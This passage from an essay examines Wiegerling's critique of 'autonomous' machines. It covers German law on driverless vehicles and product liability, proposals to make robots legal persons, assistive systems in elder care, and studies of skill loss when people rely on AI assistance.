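Germany's transport ministry took up these questions in 2016, when it appointed a commission on automated driving. The former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired the commission, whose fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Armin Grunwald, the head of Wiegerling's institute, led the working group on how people and machines interact. The Ethik-Kommission's report, *Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren* (2017), contains twenty rules.

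Under the commission's rule on accountability, the responsibility "reserved" for human beings shifts from the driver to the manufacturers and operators, and to the public bodies that decide about roads and laws. The commission never considers holding the vehicle itself responsible, and it puts the word "decision" in quotation marks when a vehicle faces one. Wiegerling would agree with all this, but listing who could be responsible does not establish that any of them did wrong in a given case.

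For vehicles that still have a driver, the commission wants it to be clear at every moment whether the person or the system is in control, and it wants manufacturers to ensure that handovers are recorded. This prevents cases in which nobody can later establish who was in charge.

For unavoidable accidents, the Ethik-Kommission gives human life priority over animals and property. It forbids sorting people by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another, but it says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. These positions are hard to reconcile, but one way is to distinguish a general policy from a choice of victim. A manufacturer that makes its cars brake in lane, because swerving hurts more people overall, lowers everybody's risk without choosing anyone to be hurt, whereas a car that steers into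 one cyclist to spare two pedestrians singles out the cyclist.

The commission thinks that nobody can program a real choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical doubt, because the choice depends on the concrete situation and on the unpredictable behavior of the people in it. Wiegerling makes a similar claim, that machines recognize types but miss singular events, but the commission has a different reason, which I find stronger. A driver who kills one person to save several breaks the law but may not be culpable, and a court decides this afterwards by looking at the special circumstances. A programmer has to write the rule before those circumstances exist, so the argument would hold even if the car perceived the situation perfectly.

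Moving the choice from the driver to the developer can leave the developer more open to blame than the driver would have been, because a developer has months to think and colleagues to ask, while a driver with half a second to react can plead panic.

### Who has which duties

In 2021, the German parliament changed the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles on approved routes. The text published online by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the justice ministry, defines a vehicle with an "autonomous driving function" as one that can perform the driving task independently, without a person driving, in a defined operating area, and that has certain technical equipment. Wiegerling considers the word "autonomous" strictly false here, but the definition describes only independent operation, which he accepts that machines can have.

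A 2021 committee text from the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, uses looser wording. It describes a vehicle that stops in the safest possible place "of its own accord" or at its supervisor's instigation. A judge can apply this without a theory of the will, because "of its own accord" means that no supervisor prompted the stop.

The 2021 act divides duties among three parties. The keeper, usually the company that runs the vehicle, must maintain it and arrange its supervision. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking and train the people who will operate it. The technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, can sit in a distant control room and need not watch all the time. If a parked van blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass only by crossing a solid line, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or rejects. The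 supervisor must also switch off the driving function when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance on approving and operating such vehicles, sets out the details. Parliament amended it in May 2026. Operators find some of the duties excessive. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association Bitkom, objects to the compulsory test drive in the pre-departure check because modern vehicles, it says, diagnose their own faults. They may do so, but the duty also lets a court ask a specific person whether they made the drive. If self-diagnosis replaced the drive, some other person would have to answer for the diagnosis.

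Wiegerling said that experts can intervene only at certain points, and the act in effect specifies some of those points and assigns people to them. Whether this is enough depends on where the points are. The supervisor learns of a problem when the vehicle detects one. If the software misclassifies a cyclist as a shadow, it detects no problem and does not alert the supervisor.

### Liability for software that learns

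A new Product Liability Act applies in Germany from 9 December 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the Bundestag passed it in October to implement EU Directive 2024/2853, and that it is the first comprehensive revision since 1989. The government's February bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), treats software, including AI systems, as a product however the supplier provides it, but exempts open-source software that people develop or provide outside a business. The parliamentary committee made its own recommendation before the vote (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), so the final wording may differ from the bill in places.

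Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law prescribes or that people are entitled to expect. But the manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have detected the defect, given the state of science and technology at the relevant time.

The responsibility gap could return here as a gap in compensation, because harmful behaviour that a system learns unexpectedly looks a lot like an undetectable defect. The Bundesregierung narrows the defence for manufacturers that keep control of a product after the sale, which includes being able to supply software updates. In those cases, a court considers whether the defect could have been detected by the time that control ended. Suppose nobody could have found a robot's fault when it went on sale in 2027, but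 researchers could by the time it hurt someone in 2029. A manufacturer that could still have sent out an update can't rely on what was unknown in 2027. The court must also consider how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

The defence still covers a fault that nobody could have detected even at the time of the accident. An injured person would then have to seek compensation from someone else. Proving a defect should be easier, since courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and the bill eases the burden of proof. Nicolas expects courts will still have to work out when a software error gives rise to a claim.

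### A shuttle hits a cyclist

The following accident is enough to test what Wiegerling's argument changes, though his essay does not discuss accidents of this kind. A town's transport company runs a driverless shuttle, limited to 18 km/h, between the station and the hospital. A woman cycles out of a side street with a large mirror strapped to her back. The cameras pick up the reflection of an empty road, and the software predicts that the lane will stay clear. The shuttle brakes too late, and she breaks her wrist.

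The transport company has to pay because it is the vehicle's keeper. Under the Road Traffic Act, a keeper is liable for injuries that arise from operating the vehicle, whether or not anyone was at fault. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary external event such as a landslide, which does not include a software error. In practice an insurer pays, because nobody can register a vehicle in Germany without liability insurance, according to parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2023). If the cyclist ignored a red light, she will probably get less.

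She can also claim against the manufacturer if the shuttle was defective. Under the bill, when several parties are liable for the same damage, she can demand the full sum from any one of them. They then divide the sum among themselves, mainly by how much each contributed to the damage. According to a 2026 correction in the EU's official journal (*Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*), the directive covers products that came onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A shuttle that was running before then falls under the older rules.

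Blame depends on what people did beforehand. Perhaps a manager at the transport company skipped the test drive, which would have revealed a badly adjusted camera. Perhaps the manufacturer's engineers had heard from another town that mirrors caused errors in the software, and put off the update until after the holidays. A prosecutor could investigate these people for negligently causing bodily harm, but not the companies, because German criminal law punishes only human beings. If everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame, but the insurer still pays. The supervisor is probably blameless in any case, because the shuttle gave no signal.

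The shuttle is not autonomous in Kant's sense, and saying so changes neither who pays nor who deserves blame. The legal term does affect payment, though using it doesn't require believing that the shuttle decided anything. A keeper is normally exempt from strict liability if the vehicle cannot go faster than 20 km/h, as with some farm machinery. In 2021, legislators removed this exemption for vehicles operating in autonomous mode. At 18 km/h, the cyclist's claim against a blameless keeper therefore depends on whether the shuttle counts as "autonomous" under the statute. The same act set the maximum compensation for deaths and injuries in an accident involving such vehicles at ten million euros, twice the usual amount.

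### Should the machine be a legal person?

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Supporters can point out that a company is also a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and owes damages, although it has no consciousness and no understanding of rules. If a robot had its own fund, an injured person could claim against the fund without finding out which of many suppliers had made the mistake.

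Wiegerling's argument does not refute the idea that a robot could be legally liable as an "electronic person". Self-consciousness may be necessary for guilt, but no legal system requires it of a company, and an electronic person would only need to be able to pay damages. His argument does rule out concluding that because a robot is liable, it is to blame and its makers are not.

A better objection is that a robot has only the money somebody puts into its fund. If the manufacturer and operator have to fill it, the fund is a kind of insurance, which legislators can require without creating a new legal person. If the fund is too small, the manufacturer can point to the robot as the liable party, and the victim goes without full compensation. Companies can abuse limited liability in the same way, but they have directors whom a court can question. In 2020, the European Parliament itself called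 legal personality for AI systems unnecessary.

The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner proposed a narrower fiction in 2018. A firm in Germany is liable when employees who carry out its contracts are at fault. When software does the same work, there may be no fault, since software cannot be at fault and the firm may have chosen and maintained it carefully. Teubner would have courts treat the software as the firm's assistant and its errors like an employee's misconduct. The firm would be liable for those errors, and the software itself would owe nothing.

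This would fill a gap in the bill, which covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not a customer who loses her savings because a bank's software gave her terrible advice. She has nobody comparable to the vehicle keeper from whom a road user can claim. But courts could reach Teubner's result without the fiction, by asking whether the advice met the standard that customers can expect from a competent adviser. They would not have to find that anyone, human or machine, had given bad advice on purpose or through carelessness.

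## What independently operating systems do to their users

Wiegerling thinks that calling machines autonomous affects how people see themselves and how much they hand over to machines. The word therefore matters to him, even though a court can settle who pays for an accident without asking whether the machine was really autonomous.

### Why a false label matters

Wiegerling places technical autonomy at the end of a series of humiliations of humanity. Copernicus moved humanity away from the centre of the universe, Darwin denied it a unique descent, and Freud denied that people are masters of their inner life. Some brain researchers then questioned whether people have a will at all. Now engineers attribute autonomy to machines, which contradicts the previous humiliation because it grants machines what the brain researchers doubted people have. But people can accept contradictory ideas, and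 he thinks calling machines autonomous can change what people believe a human being is.

Calling a machine autonomous also suggests that it will relieve its users, which encourages them to hand things over to it. In their article on digital health care, *Ethische Dimensionen der Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen*, Wiegerling and Heil (2019) write that autonomous systems deliver results that people accept as decisions, though the systems themselves decide nothing. One of their examples is software that estimates how likely a seriously ill patient is to die soon, which hospitals can use when considering a move to cheaper palliative care. If the staff follow the estimate without weighing it, they treat it as a decision, and calling the software autonomous may suggest that the weighing has already happened.

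Wiegerling cites no evidence that the word itself has this effect. A hospital short of beds might follow the estimate whatever the software was called. Researchers could test his claim by giving two groups of doctors the same program under different names and counting how often each group overruled it. The rest of his argument concerns the systems themselves, so it doesn't depend on the result. *The question of ethics in ambient intelligence* (2015) already says in its abstract that autonomous systems "have a capacity to incapacitate the user".

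### How relief turns into incapacitation

The idea of relief (*Entlastung*) comes from the German philosopher Arnold Gehlen, who described human beings as biologically deficient. Their instincts and senses are weaker than those of other animals, and they survive because tools, habits and institutions spare them from treating every situation as new. Gehlen also saw that habits make people sluggish.

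Wiegerling sees a danger in removing resistance, because people acquire skills by running into things that do not do what they want. An untrained diver hits the water painfully, but with training she learns to slip in and hardly feel it. Ordinary tools still offer resistance; a blunt carpenter's plane, for example, is hard to push. An independently operating system is supposed to clear obstacles away before its user notices them, so the user loses the chance to learn, then the ability to intervene, and finally control.

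Wiegerling mentions an implant that measures a diabetic's blood sugar and releases insulin automatically, but he does not work through the example step by step. A diabetic who injects herself learns what a plate of pasta or a long walk does to her blood sugar. With the implant, she has no reason to find out because the level stays steady. After some years she no longer knows how much insulin a meal requires, so she could not take over if the implant failed. She also can't tell whether it is working well and has to trust its makers' choices.

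This outcome can be avoided. People control many processes without watching them, although Wiegerling says that we can neither control nor steer what we cannot perceive. The woman could set a maximum dose, and her doctor could check the implant's records every month. The implant may also have given her more decisions than it took away, because she can now travel alone and eat when her friends eat. Few people today can light a fire without matches or a lighter, but we don't consider them incapacitated. Losing a skill incapacitates someone in Wiegerling's sense only if it leaves them less able to decide how to live.

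Wiegerling blurs this distinction in his 2024 essay. Near the beginning, he writes that technology is justified partly because it opens up new possibilities for action, but near the end he writes that the more people relieve themselves of burdens, the fewer such possibilities they have. He avoids this contradiction in his earlier work on care by asking what the relief is for.

### Assistance in old age

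*Entlastung vs. Entmündigung* ("Relief vs. Incapacitation", 2014) begins by claiming that an ageing society cannot cope humanely without assistive systems. Wiegerling thinks it is probably too late to find enough people to care for everyone who is old, ill or disabled. Money is limited, relatives have jobs, and fewer people live among family or neighbours they know. He expects the systems to leave their users somewhat isolated, and adds that one could cynically say they also soothe the relatives' consciences.

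He therefore asks when the systems are acceptable. They should replace a person's lost abilities or restore weakened ones, so that she can act as independently as possible. A person relieved of everything would have nothing left to decide and would no longer be leading a life. He adds a principle from Catholic social teaching, subsidiarity, which forbids taking over what people can decide and do for themselves.

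Wiegerling considers withholding manageable choices from people a first step towards incapacitating them, even when it is supposedly for their own good. Suppose an 82-year-old man with high blood sugar wants to order a cake for his granddaughter's birthday, but the shopping system no longer shows him cakes. He has lost a decision, even though the system has not forced him to do anything. An autonomous person can act against her health for the sake of something else she values, or for a moment's pleasure. Wiegerling asks only for manageable choices because too many options can also discourage people from acting. He does not say who determines what is manageable, and a manufacturer could remove an inconvenient choice by calling it confusing.

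Wiegerling argues that users must also be able to leave the system for a while, unless they need it to survive. Most users are laypeople, and some are too ill to operate the system. He does not count this as incapacitation, provided the system can show what it is doing and is simple to control and switch off. To meet these conditions, engineers would have to partly give up their aim of making the interface disappear.

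Wiegerling concedes that even a short exit can be fatal, and that a temporary restriction may suit a person's long-term intentions better than her momentary mood. This makes his rule hard to apply. A woman who gets confused at night might ask for the alarm on her front door to stay on until morning, and then try to turn it off at 3 a.m. Keeping it on respects her earlier decision but overrides what she wants now. He sets severe dementia aside as a question of dignity, where autonomy no longer arises. But many people who need care are confused only some of the time, and he gives no way to choose between their conflicting wishes.

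### Krings's reply

Bettina-Johanna Krings, a colleague at Wiegerling's institute, replied to him three months later in the same journal. *Technische Assistenz- und Pflegesysteme in Zeiten des demografischen Wandels* (Krings 2014) describes her reply as more a change of discipline, from philosophy to sociology and feminist theory, than a criticism, but several of her points are objections.

She notices that Wiegerling keeps naming the old, the ill and the disabled together, as if they were one group distinct from normal people. Old people differ from one another at least as much as young people do, and some people whom others call disabled reject the term. She mentions a deaf American couple who regarded deafness as a cultural identity and chose a sperm donor from a deaf family. She thinks that incapacitation starts well before anyone installs a device, and that treating old people as all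 alike is part of it.

Wiegerling can accept this, because his own article says that incapacitation occurs when others see someone *only* as ill, disabled or old, a definition that does not mention machines. But the definition also applies to his own writing. In 2024 he generalises again, this time about countries, reporting that Germans fear care robots will isolate people, while the Japanese would rather have a machine than a person wash them in intimate places. Some Germans surely share that preference, so a carer would have to ask.

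Krings also objects that Wiegerling assumes the need for technology without examining it. Forecasts of a care shortage rest on reliable population figures, but they usually leave out institutions, social conditions, and the health and education policies that helped cause the shortage of nurses. Companies looking for new markets and public research programmes also push for technical solutions. Wiegerling cannot answer this objection from his principles alone, because whether a country could train and keep enough carers is an empirical question, and he offers no figures. If it could, the isolation he accepts in return for care would be partly avoidable.

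Krings's remaining objection is that Wiegerling discusses autonomy only within a setting that is already technical. An old man may be able to choose between three settings for his fall sensor without being asked whether he would prefer a neighbour with a key to check on him. Krings thinks that finding out what a frail person wants takes repeated contact with a carer who attends to gestures and bodily reactions as well as words. Subsidiarity gives Wiegerling a partial answer, because it favours leaving things to the man and his neighbours where they can manage. But nearly all his practical demands concern the system's design, and a feature such as an off switch would not provide the man with a neighbour's help.

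### The reason machine

Wiegerling extends the worry from care to morality with what he calls a "reason machine" (*Vernunftmaschine*), a system that reconciles a person's wishes with the law, social norms and other people's interests. Suppose a man likes to practise the trumpet after lunch, when the woman downstairs takes a nap. The system might detect the conflict and fill his early afternoons with errands, so that he practises at four. The neighbours avoid an argument, but he never learns that she was trying to sleep after lunch.

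A person guided by an independently operating system can behave considerately without thinking about anyone else. Wiegerling fears that people would hand over their autonomy in Kant's sense to such a system. It would steer them so gently that they wouldn't notice, or would believe that their own wishes had counted. If somebody resisted, he expects that programs designed to persuade would follow. The system may also be unfair. Wiegerling warned in 2014 that an assistive system reflects a society's ranking of values, and that if efficiency comes first, the system can disguise inhumane conditions.

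Wiegerling also thinks that a reason machine would lack *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom to judge what a particular situation calls for. Rules do not always fit, and applying them well depends on the culture and character of the person acting. He argues that the machine reduces the situation to typical features, but this argument is no stronger here than it was for self-driving cars.

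The argument works better when applied to the user. Aristotle thought that people acquire practical wisdom through experience, which is why he thought the young lack it. The trumpet player would have gained some by knocking on the woman's door, making a clumsy offer and seeing her face. If the system arranges everything, however well, he gains none, so the reason machine is another example of lost competence.

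Wiegerling and Heil raise a similar worry about self-driving cars. They suggest that trying to build ethical rules into calculations may undermine the individual's willingness to take responsibility, but they do not say how.

### Evidence of lost skills

Wiegerling and Heil expect professionals to lose competence too. If doctors trust data too much, they may lose tacit knowledge and intuition, which could cancel out the gains in quality. Wiegerling and Heil think hospitals will still need doctors who can cope in a crisis, as the pilot Chesley Sullenberger did when he landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after its engines failed.

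A study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, comes close to testing this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Nineteen doctors at four Polish centres, with an average of 28 years' experience, did 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and 648 without using it in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

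The software may not have caused the fall. The patients examined before and after the software was introduced differed in some respects, and the researchers adjusted for only several of these differences. They also did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes could also explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in either adenomas or advanced adenomas per examination. But adenomas per examination did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, which is roughly the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. The rate of advanced adenomas did not change, but the doctors found only about ninety in all, too few to rule out a similar decline.

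If the effect is real, it supports Wiegerling's prediction better than his explanation. The software draws attention to a problem and does not remove it before the doctor can notice. Skills built up over decades are also unlikely to disappear in three months. The doctors may have searched less actively, since Zhou cites another study in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had the software.

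Patients may still benefit overall. Zhou also reports a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with such software and 36.7% without. But Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of that gap could be due to doctors who had got used to the software doing worse without it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, used a stronger design, randomly assigning 354 people to solve fifteen fraction problems alone or with an AI assistant that gave answers on request. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Those who had used the AI did worse and were less persistent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants in total. At that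 size, the average AI user would do worse than roughly two thirds of the people who had worked alone.

This fits the first step of Wiegerling's account, because people who ask for answers get less practice. It does not show that anyone permanently lost a skill. The harm was concentrated among participants who asked for solutions rather than hints, but they chose what to ask for, so they may have been weaker or less interested from the start.

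Help can also build competence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were largest among people who had asked it to explain concepts. This contradicts Wiegerling's sweeping 2024 claim that relief reduces people's possibilities for action, but fits his 2014 view that the effect depends on what the relief is for.

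Design probably matters as well. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Making help slightly harder to get might therefore protect some skills, which gives engineers a reason to follow Wiegerling's advice and keep the interface noticeable. But these studies tested doctors, learners and puzzle solvers, who can manage an extra step. A frail person living alone might not manage it and could go without help.
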